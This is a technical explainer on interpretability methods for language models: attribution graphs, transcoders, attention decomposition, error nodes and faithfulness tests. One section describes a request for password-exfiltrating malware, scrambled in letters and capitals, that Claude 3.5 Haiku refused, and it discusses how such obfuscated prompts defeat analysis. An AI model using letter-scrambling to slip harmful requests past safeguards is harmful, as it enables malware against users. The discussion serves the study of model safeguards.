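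The experiment also suggests how much a frozen pattern can hide. When the researchers froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They attribute this to the loss of compensation, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. A local replacement model also lacks this compensation, so changing one head could seem to have a larger effect there than it has in the underlying model.

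For the question about World War II, the new method supports the earlier guess. The heads that retrieve the letter score "correct answer" features highly even when these are paired only with the query-side bias, so the heads always favor correct answers. This preference is stronger when query-side features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B, and adding them to option A or C, changed the model's answer as this account predicts.

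### How Haiku checks that a banana is yellow

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku outputs "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it outputs "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, through a similar mix of "banana" features and generic noun features. The mix differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The attention heads carrying the edges did explain them. One set, called concordance heads, carried the edges in the "yellow" prompt, and another set,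 called discordance heads, carried them in the "red" prompt.

QK attributions explained why the concordance and discordance heads behave differently. A "yellow" feature on the query side and "banana" features on the key side raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. With "red" in place of "yellow", the effects were reversed. The check for whether the color matches the fruit happens in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit writes a different result depending on which heads attend to "banana". A graph with frozen patterns omits this check because it takes the attention patterns as given.

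To test this, the researchers ran the "yellow" prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because the model accepts a statement only after several checks succeed.

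The same heads behaved the same way on "18+5=23?" and on a version with 6 in place of 5. On the query side, the relevant features were for numbers that go up in fives, so again the model seems to have tested a property of the sum without computing it first. This is good evidence that the heads can cause the answer, but weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute to it, since scaling up a head's output makes it stronger than usual. Two kinds of prompt are also too few to establish how general the mechanism is.

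### Competition between positions, and inputs hidden by errors

QK attributions explain a single attention score, but the attention pattern depends on the differences between scores. In the two-position example, adding 3 to both scores would leave the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. A pair of features that added 3 at every position would therefore top the list of contributors without affecting the pattern. If we ignore normalization, any term in the formula that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side bias also contributes the same amount at every key position, so the softmax cancels it.

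The weight on one position can also change while its own score stays the same. If the prompt had one more early token with the same score as position 1, the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.375. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it did not attend to others. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way of finding the important cases of inhibition and look for them by hand.

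Reconstruction errors also limit the explanation. In the World War II question, the "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. How the model combines the two across tokens is unknown, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other positions. Splitting the scores traces the choice of "B" back to the recognition of 1945 but doesn't explain that recognition, so the factual recall needed to answer the question is still missing.

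The method also assumes that it makes sense to explain each head separately. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that studying heads one at a time could be misleading, because one behaviour may be spread over several heads, each with its own QK circuit.

### Replacing the attention layers

If heads are the wrong units, one option is to train a sparse substitute for attention, just as transcoders substitute for MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, using a module called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). They argue that attention has its own form of superposition, in which one head contributes to several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads. For instance, "successor" heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms. About a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread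 over more than one of the original heads.

A Lorsa module receives the input of an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. It has thousands of small attention heads, or units, and each one reads a single direction and writes a single direction. The activation of unit h at position i is

z_i^h = Σ_j A_ij^h (w_v^h · x_j)

where A^h is the unit's own attention pattern and w_v^h is the direction it reads. The unit then writes z_i^h times a fixed output direction. At each position only the K units with the largest activations contribute, and the module sets the rest to zero. Since z is a sum over earlier positions, a researcher can see at once which tokens activated a unit.

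The module's query-key side is less sparse. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions, which suggests that computing where to attend takes several dimensions even for a simple job. They kept the original size and saved parameters by sharing query and key weights within groups of units.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
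| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query-key circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

Lorsa's units are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia, scored by a language model, Lorsa's units scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. In Llama, on the prompt "36+62=", three units carried the number 36 to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three. Three more units did the same for 62.

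OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined these modules with transcoders. The release notes for *Llamascopium*, the group's software library, date the result to February 2026 and call it a complete replacement model, because sparse units now replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the modules' size as 16k units, with K set to 64.

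In these graphs, each active Lorsa unit is its own node, alongside the transcoder features. An effect that previously crossed between tokens along an unlabelled edge now passes through a unit that a researcher can inspect. Selecting the unit shows the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that most influenced where it attended. The graph therefore includes an explanation of attention and still uses transcoders, which Kamath and colleagues had to give up to get such an explanation.

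Some of the original problem remains because a Lorsa unit computes its attention pattern with a softmax. Its activation is a linear function of earlier features only while that pattern and the normalization denominators are held constant. The list of query and key features is therefore a separate explanation added alongside the linear effects, and it still misses competition between positions.

A substitute for attention also introduces errors. A local version needs an error term for every attention output, as well as every MLP output, to match the underlying model exactly. Kamath and colleagues rejected two similar designs because errors accumulated, so the share of influence from error nodes is the figure to check before trusting such a graph.

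Training rewards a Lorsa module for matching the attention layer's output, not its attention patterns. He and colleagues found that Lorsa's query-key circuits are not just copies of those in the original layer. An explanation of why a Lorsa unit attended to a token may therefore be correct for that unit but wrong for the heads it replaces.

### Making attention sparser

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) takes a trained model and continues training it with a gate on every connection between two tokens in every head. Each gate is either open or closed, with a probability of opening that depends on the query and the key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target.

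GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, while the share of connections in use fell to 0.22%. The passages were 64 tokens long, so the average head made fewer than ten connections per passage. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 and 0.44% of connections remained.

They then trained CLTs on the original and the sparse GPT-2, drew ten attribution graphs and measured how much of each edge depended on each part of the attention layers. They did this by recomputing the edge with one head blocked and taking the difference, which avoids listing the paths. The shares can overlap, since a path through two heads counts towards both. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. Analysing one graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because a closed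 gate has no effect and needs no calculation.

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the logit for "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of those five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", which is consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found when Haiku completed a similar sentence in French.

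However, the sparse model is a different model, so its simple circuits may not be the ones the original GPT-2 uses. Removing normalization from GPT-2 had the same drawback. This may not matter much to someone who can choose which model to deploy, but it matters a great deal to someone investigating why an existing model gave a particular answer. The researchers trained CLTs only for GPT-2, because the cost for OLMo was prohibitive, so the figure of 16.1 comes from a model with 124 million parameters.

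### Explaining attention without a replacement model

Researchers can also break down attention scores using only the underlying model's weights. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts, to a head's W_QK. The score becomes

score = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_q)(w_k · x_k)

with x_q and x_k as the residual streams at the query and key positions. Each term pairs one direction on the query side, u_k, with one on the key side, w_k, and has a fixed strength σ_k. A head whose queries and keys have 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms, against thousands of feature pairs, and there is nothing to train and no reconstruction error.

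In practice, a few terms make up most of the score. The method keeps those terms, discards the rest of the head's input as noise, and checks which earlier heads wrote along the directions it kept. This generally leaves a small set of earlier heads whose outputs are enough to explain what the later head did.

The mathematics does not guarantee that the directions correspond to concepts. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tests whether they do in a toy model whose true features are known. Early in training, the score for an input with one relevant pair of features was spread over many of the head's ten terms. Later, a single term accounted for nearly all of the score, and that term's size tracked the strength of the features in the input. The true features of a language model are unknown, so the toy result makes the same alignment plausible there but does not prove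 it.

The 2024 method traces communication only between attention heads. It would explain the "Aunt Sally" prompt with a short list of earlier heads and the directions they wrote, and someone would still have to interpret those directions.

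## Why are error nodes needed, and what do they contain?

A transcoder misses part of each MLP output. Adding that part to the graph as error nodes makes the features and errors sum to the true output, and shows how much the features leave unexplained. But the graph can't be traced back past an error node, because it doesn't explain where the node's value comes from. Researchers only partly understand what errors contain, and most of their evidence comes from autoencoders.

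### The alternatives to an error node

Without the errors, the graph would describe the uncorrected replacement model, which often gives a different answer from the underlying model. In the two-position example, leaving out the errors lowered the logit from 4.7 to 4.488. If a rival token had a logit of 4.6, this drop would make the rival the top token.

Error nodes can be left out when the goal is to explain the replacement model's own output. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds transcoders to a base model so that it imitates a second model. Its graphs have no error nodes because they explain responses generated by the imitation. Explaining a response from the second model itself would require error nodes.

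A more tempting option is to spread the missing part over the active features, so that the features and embeddings alone add up to the right total. In the example, feature f wrote 2.8 where the MLP wrote 3, and feature g wrote 1.89 where the MLP wrote 2.0. Multiplying the first by 3/2.8 and the second by 2.0/1.89 closes both gaps. The direct effects of the two embeddings, f and g on the logit are then

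1.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 2.00 = 4.70

But f now has a direct effect of 0.90, although its output accounts for only 0.84. A reader also couldn't tell from the graph that the features had missed anything.

In a real model, the missing part is a vector, and rescaling the active features can't fully recover it. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted about 56 active features per token in a transcoder for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, two thirds of the way through its layers. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The output vectors of 56 features span at most 56 dimensions, so rescaling them can't restore anything the MLP wrote in other directions.

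*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tried something close to this with autoencoders. It kept the learned directions but, for each input, chose new activations that best fit it with the same number of active features. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%.

Keeping the errors as separate constants avoids both problems. In the example, the attributions to f and g include only their own contributions, and a reader can see that 4.5% of the logit is unexplained.

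### Why no edges lead into an error node

The graph treats each error as a constant, but the error would change with the layer's input, because both the MLP's output and the transcoder's depend on that input. (A CLT's error also depends on the features active at earlier layers.) Hanna and Ameisen describe error nodes as sources, like the token embeddings, with edges leading out to features and logits but none leading in.

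In the two-position example, the layer-1 error is 0.2 at position 1, where the embedding is 2, and zero at position 2, where the embedding is 1. The layer-1 MLP reads only the embedding, so the embedding must cause the error. The graph can't show this, so it understates the embedding's effect. At position 1, the residual stream after layer 1 is 5. All of it comes from the embedding, whose full effect on the logit is therefore 5 × 0.3 × 1.7 = 2.55. The graph traces 2.448 of this back to the embedding and the other 0.102 only as far as the error node.

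In a larger graph, the break can fall in the middle of a chain. Suppose a word in the prompt causes the MLP at layer 5 to write a concept for which the transcoder has no feature, and this concept activates a feature at layer 8. The graph will have an edge from the layer-5 error node to the layer-8 feature, but no path from the word through the missing concept, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe this by writing that error nodes "pop out of nowhere".

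Researchers could assign inputs to an error node by tracing back through the original MLP, but this would bring back the neurons the transcoder is meant to avoid, and the resulting edges would not generally add up to the error.

Another way to find an error node's inputs, which takes less compute, is to predict the error from features elsewhere in the model. Engels and colleagues tried this for an autoencoder on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, using a linear map from the reconstructions of the components that feed into that point. The map explained 6% to 10% of the error. They suggest that even this partial prediction could help circuit analysis, though about nine tenths of the error would still have no traceable source.

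### How much influence errors have

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both use the same positive, rescaled effects as the average path length. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives clear definitions:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without starting at an error node.
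- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and embeddings instead of errors, averaged over the nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

We can interpret the scores using a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its scaled effect. The walk must end at an embedding or an error node, since no edges lead into either. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding. The completeness score is one minus the average probability, per step, of landing on an error node. In the two-position example, the replacement score is 0.955 and the completeness score is 0.974.

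Ameisen and colleagues give the scores of two graphs for a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". Both sets of transcoders have 10 million features.

| | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

By this measure, 39% of the influence on the output starts at errors in the CLT graph, compared with 63% in the PLT graph. The completeness scores are almost equal, so a step backwards is about as likely to reach an error in either graph (20% for the CLT, 22% for the PLT). The PLT graph does worse mainly because its paths are longer, which gives them more chances to reach an error. The average walk is about two steps in the CLT graph (0.39 / 0.20) and nearly three in the PLT graph (0.63 / 0.22).

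These shares are not fractions of the logit, because the scores ignore signs. Two errors that push the logit in opposite directions both count in full, even if they cancel. One prompt is also weak evidence about the average. On 260 passages, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

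The graphs people read explain less than the full graphs because software first prunes the nodes with little influence. To account for this, Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors. The next table gives their results for an acronym prompt. The first column is the share of total node influence that pruning keeps.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
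| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting leaves only 55 nodes to interpret, but 30% of those nodes' weighted input comes from errors or from nodes that have been removed from the graph. Diagrams in published case studies usually show only part of the remaining graph, and Ameisen and colleagues call the circuits they describe a partial account of the computation.

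Recent scores for open models are higher. Draye and colleagues report a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though the models and prompts differ from Anthropic's.

A high replacement score doesn't make a graph easy to understand, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from MLP neurons, treating the neurons they left out as the error. Including every neuron leaves no error and gives a score of 1.0, but the graph then has thousands of units per layer, and each may respond to several unrelated things. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

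*Turn-Averaged SAEs* reports another case where a smaller reconstruction error did not bring a better score. It compares three kinds of autoencoder on 300 conversations. The "nested" kind had a slightly larger error per token than the ordinary kind (0.167 against 0.162) but the best replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length.

The error nodes' influence may also be informative in itself. *CodeCircuit* (2026) tries to tell from attribution graphs whether generated code is correct. It draws a graph for each line of code using Gemma 2 2B and measures, among other things, the total influence of the error nodes, as a rough guide to how much of the computation the transcoders failed to capture.

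### A scrambled request for malware

An average score can hide prompts on which the errors dominate completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such prompt, given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku refuses the user's request for an Office macro that searches for passwords and exfiltrates them, even though the user has scrambled the letters and capitals, so that "exfiltrates" becomes "EtEIaFTxLRS".

In the attribution graph, features related to refusal are active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are errors, so we can't trace what activated these features. The model may have worked out the word "exfiltrates", reacted to "passwords" alone, or treated the scrambling itself as suspicious. These reasons to refuse would lead to different behaviour on other prompts.

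Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. Still, the CLT failed on text that the underlying model could handle. This is a serious limitation for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because the prompts used are often unusual on purpose.

The error nodes' outgoing edges still show the layers and positions where the missing computation took place and which features it affected, but not what that computation was.

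### Size and importance

An error vector can contain several things at once. If the MLP writes a concept that the transcoder has no feature for, the error supplies it. If a transcoder feature is active when it shouldn't be, the error contains the negative of that feature's output, which cancels it. An error node with a large effect may therefore be correcting a feature rather than adding something the features lack.

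The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a corrected neuron baseline that, on Gemma 3 4B, left much more of the MLP outputs unexplained than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without bringing the predictions closer. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. Part of the baseline's advantage may come from training, since the correction was trained partly on the model's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained only on layer outputs.

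A 2024 experiment found that small autoencoder errors can matter more than their size suggests. A researcher replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 Small with either an autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. Averaged over 2 million tokens, the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when the researcher replaced only one token's vector, so it wasn't just a result of errors at different positions reinforcing each other.

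At first, this suggested that autoencoders fail in an especially harmful way. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies that weaken this conclusion. These studies also moved the activation by a fixed distance, but along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Against this baseline, the autoencoder's errors did not have an unusually large effect. A likely explanation is that a model hardly responds to changes in most random directions because its activations rarely vary along them. If so, the errors lie in directions the model uses, as we would expect if they contain real information.

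### The predictable half of an autoencoder's error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of an autoencoder's error can be read off from its input. They fitted a matrix B so that

x − SAE(x) ≈ Bx

where x is the activation and SAE(x) is its reconstruction. They used autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting each matrix on 150,000 activations and testing it on about 97,000 others. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and about half in a typical case.

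This makes sense if an activation is a sum of feature directions and the autoencoder has learned only some of them. The strength of a missing feature is then roughly a linear function of the activation, so a matrix can recover it. The linear part of the error would consist largely of features that a bigger autoencoder could learn, and it did shrink as the autoencoders grew. Engels and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder makes every activation slightly too short and the matrix just adds back the missing length. Bx would then point in the same direction as x, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

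The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. To see whether it also contained features, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are too small to prove that the two parts differ in kind, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features.

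The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added back one part of the error at a time and ran the rest of the model, each part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

They also found that large autoencoders made their largest errors on the same tokens as small ones. If this holds for CLTs, a bigger CLT would have smaller errors overall, but the scrambled malware request would probably still be among the prompts it reconstructs worst.

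### What the errors do in subject-verb agreement

Error nodes predate attribution graphs. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which describe how a model performs a task using autoencoder features and include the reconstruction errors as additional nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that removing the residual-stream errors from such a circuit severely disrupts the model, so the circuit's interpretable features depend on errors that nobody has interpreted.

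In 2025, a group of researchers tried to find out what those errors do in Gemma 2 2B. They used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next word should be "go" and not "goes". The model has to match the verb to "girls", even though "assistants" is closer. For each sentence, they measured m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

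F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

m_model is measured on the full model, m_circuit on a version in which every node outside the circuit is set to its average value over the dataset, and m_empty on a version in which every node is set to its average. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than the version with every node averaged.

This ratio is unstable when the model gives the two forms similar logits, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model favoured the correct form by a logit difference of more than 4. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered the average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53. The original average had not shown that the circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

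The most important errors were at the last word of the sentence, "hate". When the researchers replaced those errors with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Replacing the errors in any few neighbouring layers had only a moderate effect, but replacing all of those between layers 11 and 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

They suspected that the errors held intermediate steps of a computation. At layer 18, the circuit has a feature for a plural subject, preceded by a long run of error nodes. Perhaps several layers build this feature together, each writing a part that means little by itself. An autoencoder trained on one layer would miss the parts and detect only the complete feature. This would be a form of cross-layer superposition, the hypothesis that a model can spread a feature over several layers as well as over many neurons.

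The researchers tested whether the errors serve only to compute the plural-subject feature by averaging out the errors and then restoring selected features to their original values. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone did not repair the model. Restoring the 25 most important features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

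The result shows that much of what the errors contribute passes through a few dozen features around layer 18. But the same result would appear if the errors contained ordinary features that the autoencoders had missed, since those could also feed into the layer 18 features. The researchers thought this less plausible, because about twelve autoencoders in a row would have to miss the same features in a very common grammatical task. They had planned to look for the spread-out features directly with crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on several layers at once, but could not get them to train well.

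When they repeated the experiment with the errors set to zero instead of to their averages, restoring features helped more, and faithfulness reached 1.0 with 100 restored features from each layer. This result is hard to explain simply, because zero is a more unusual value for the model, so restoring features should have helped less.

A reader of the study raised the more basic objection that removing the errors leaves just a reconstruction of the residual stream, which may be unlike any activations that occurred in training. Later layers might fail for that reason alone, even if the errors contained no information about the sentence. The reader suggested testing this by splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts, as Engels and colleagues did. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might simply be keeping the activations similar to those in training.

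One of the researchers replied that inserting the errors from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject raises the logit of the plural verb. Both sets of errors come from normal runs, so they must differ in something related to the subject. The reader agreed that this made the objection much weaker, but thought both explanations could be partly true. The study did not include the suggested test.

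### From autoencoder errors to transcoder errors

The experiments on GPT-2 Small, the split into linear and nonlinear parts, and the work on subject-verb agreement are all about autoencoders. A CLT's errors differ from an autoencoder's, so these findings may not fully apply to CLTs.

The clearest difference between residual-stream autoencoders and CLTs is what their errors cover. An autoencoder on the residual stream reconstructs the sum of everything written to the stream so far, so removing its error damages the work of all earlier layers at once. A CLT's error is only the missing part of one MLP's output, and the residual stream still carries everything else forward. In the grammar task, removing the errors of autoencoders on MLP and attention outputs did far less harm than removing those on the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, errors in attention outputs changed the predictions only 0.9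 to 1.7 times as much as random vectors. The most dramatic results therefore probably overstate the harm from removing a CLT's errors, though removing all of them together still does a lot of damage.

About half of an autoencoder's error was found to be linear in its input, but that fraction doesn't apply to transcoders, because an autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder approximates the output of a nonlinear function of its input. Some of a transcoder's error must still be linear in its input, because adding a direct linear connection reduces the error. Adding this connection doesn't always improve the graph.

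Cross-layer superposition, where several layers each write part of a feature, might be less of a problem for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature can supply all the parts because it writes to many layers. But it reads at only one layer, so it can't supply them all if the information it needs becomes available only after the layer that writes the first part.

Swapping errors between prompts would also work for a CLT and requires no new training. For the malware request, a researcher could scramble a harmless request in the same way, with the same number of tokens, and insert its errors into the malware request. If the refusal features weakened, the errors they replaced must have carried information about what the user was asking for. If nothing changed, the scrambling itself would be a more likely cause of the refusal.

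## Does exact agreement on a prompt mean the same mechanism?

No, exact agreement doesn't mean the two models use the same mechanism. If the transcoders always output zero, each error is the MLP's entire output. Adding the errors back still reproduces the underlying model's activations and logits exactly, but the local replacement model has no active features and explains nothing about what the MLPs do.

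The match is equally exact for a good transcoder and a useless one. In the two-position example, a zero transcoder gives errors of 3 at layer 1 and 2.0 at layer 2, and the logit is still 4.7. The replacement score, however, drops from 0.955 to 0.38 because errors now supply 2.90 of the logit.

The difference shows up when something changes. The next table gives the residual stream at position 1 after layer 1, on the original prompt and after the embedding at that position is reduced from 2 to 1 with the errors held fixed.

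| | Embedding of 2 | Embedding of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 5 | 1 |
| Local replacement model with feature f | 5 | 1.2 |
| Local replacement model with a zero transcoder | 5 | 4 |

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which approximates a complicated function near one chosen point. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at x = 5 the line gives 21 and the curve 25.

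The comparison makes the local replacement model look slightly better than it is. The line has the same value and slope as the curve at x = 3, so it stays accurate for small changes in x. Error nodes guarantee only the same value. With a zero transcoder, the MLP's contribution stays fixed when its input changes, so even a tiny change can give the wrong result. A trained transcoder may do better, but that has to be measured.

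### How the two models respond to the same change

Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how closely the two models agree in their responses to changes. To measure it on 18L, they made the same change in both models at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in activations at every later layer. The local replacement model kept its errors constant, but inactive features could switch on. Attention patterns stayed frozen in both models, so the test leaves out any divergence that changes in those patterns would cause.

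They tried three kinds of change:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream
- adding a random vector to the residual stream
- changing the activation of a feature in an earlier layer

They think changing an earlier feature is the most realistic test. A random vector may point in directions the model hardly uses, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

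One layer after the change, the two responses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and an average normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the responses were equally long, this angle alone would give a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so they probably differ mostly in direction at this stage. With the largest CLT, the similarity one layer after the change was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

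The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The response's direction gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can be so wrong that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause.

Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct normal MLP outputs more accurately. So a lower reconstruction error doesn't show that a CLT will respond correctly to changes. PLTs did about as well as CLTs on direction and had a smaller squared error one layer later, before their errors began to build up.

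Another experiment was more encouraging. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the attribution graph from the underlying model and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on the later ones, counting paths of any length. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the graph and the experiment put all the pairs of features in the same order. In a similar test, a feature's influence on the output predicted how much removing it changed the model's predictions. Influence was a better predictor than the feature's direct effect on the logit, and a much better one than its activation.

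The two experiments are compatible. The rank correlation didn't measure the sign or absolute size of the effects, and the local replacement model did worst on absolute size. The removals also covered only three layers, starting at the layer where the feature reads, so some of the later features were close to the change. A graph can therefore be a good guide to which features matter on a prompt even if it poorly predicts how much the output would change without them.

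### Why direct effects nearly always pass the test

Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is close to automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A raises feature B, and a researcher removes A from the underlying model and finds that B falls. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such a result is "nearly forced" when attention patterns are frozen, so it does little to confirm the edge from A to B.

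This is because the graph and the experiment do the same calculation. The graph multiplies A's output vector by the frozen attention and residual path, and then by B's encoder vector. The experiment subtracts A's output vector from the residual stream, lets the same path carry the change forward, and applies the same encoder vector to the result. Two features with random weights would therefore pass too. The experiment can, however, test whether C and the word's score also fall, because those effects depend on how the model's own MLPs respond.

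The two-position example shows that the graph can predict a feature's preactivation correctly and still get the logit wrong. Removing feature f from the underlying model subtracts 2.8 from the residual stream at position 1. With attention frozen, this lowers the value at position 2 from 2.70 to 1.86. Feature g reads that value, so its preactivation falls by 0.84, as the graph predicts. The graph also predicts a final logit of 3.272, which is correct only if the real layer-2 MLP writes 1.412 when it reads 1.86. If the MLP wrote 0.5 instead, the logit would be 2.36. The construction allows this because the transcoder and error term together had to match the MLP only at an input of 2.70.

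In experiments with a CLT, adding a feature's vector at every layer it writes to could count its effect twice, because the MLP output it helps to reconstruct at layer 3 may itself depend on what it wrote at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding the model to those values. The real MLPs can't respond to the change within that range, so the experiment tests knock-on effects only in later layers, and the result for B is guaranteed if the range ends where B reads.

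The researchers also had a lot of freedom in the published case studies. They usually changed a group of related features together, tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations, because setting them to zero had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. It can show that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but few experiments check the graph's predictions of how much each feature affects every other.

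Tests of knock-on effects can still be informative. On "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit didn't change, as the graph predicts by having separate paths for magnitude and final digit. The new final digit would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports two separate paths but doesn't confirm the details of either.

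### Fitting the outputs by other means

The layer-1 MLP in the two-position example writes 3 when it reads 2, and 0 when it reads 1. Suppose it does this by computing 3 × ReLU(x − 1). A transcoder with one feature, a threshold of 1.5 and a decoder weight of 1.5 also writes 3 and 0 for those inputs. If no other inputs occur in training, its training error is zero. But for an input of 3, the MLP writes 6 and the transcoder writes 4.5. For an input of 1.4, the MLP writes 1.2 and the transcoder writes 0.

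The same could happen to a CLT trained on billions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the MLPs and fail on unusual inputs. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not faithfulness to the MLPs' computation. They also suggest that their graphs may be simple partly because the CLT uses shortcuts, replacing the MLPs' nonlinear computation with a linear approximation that is often right.

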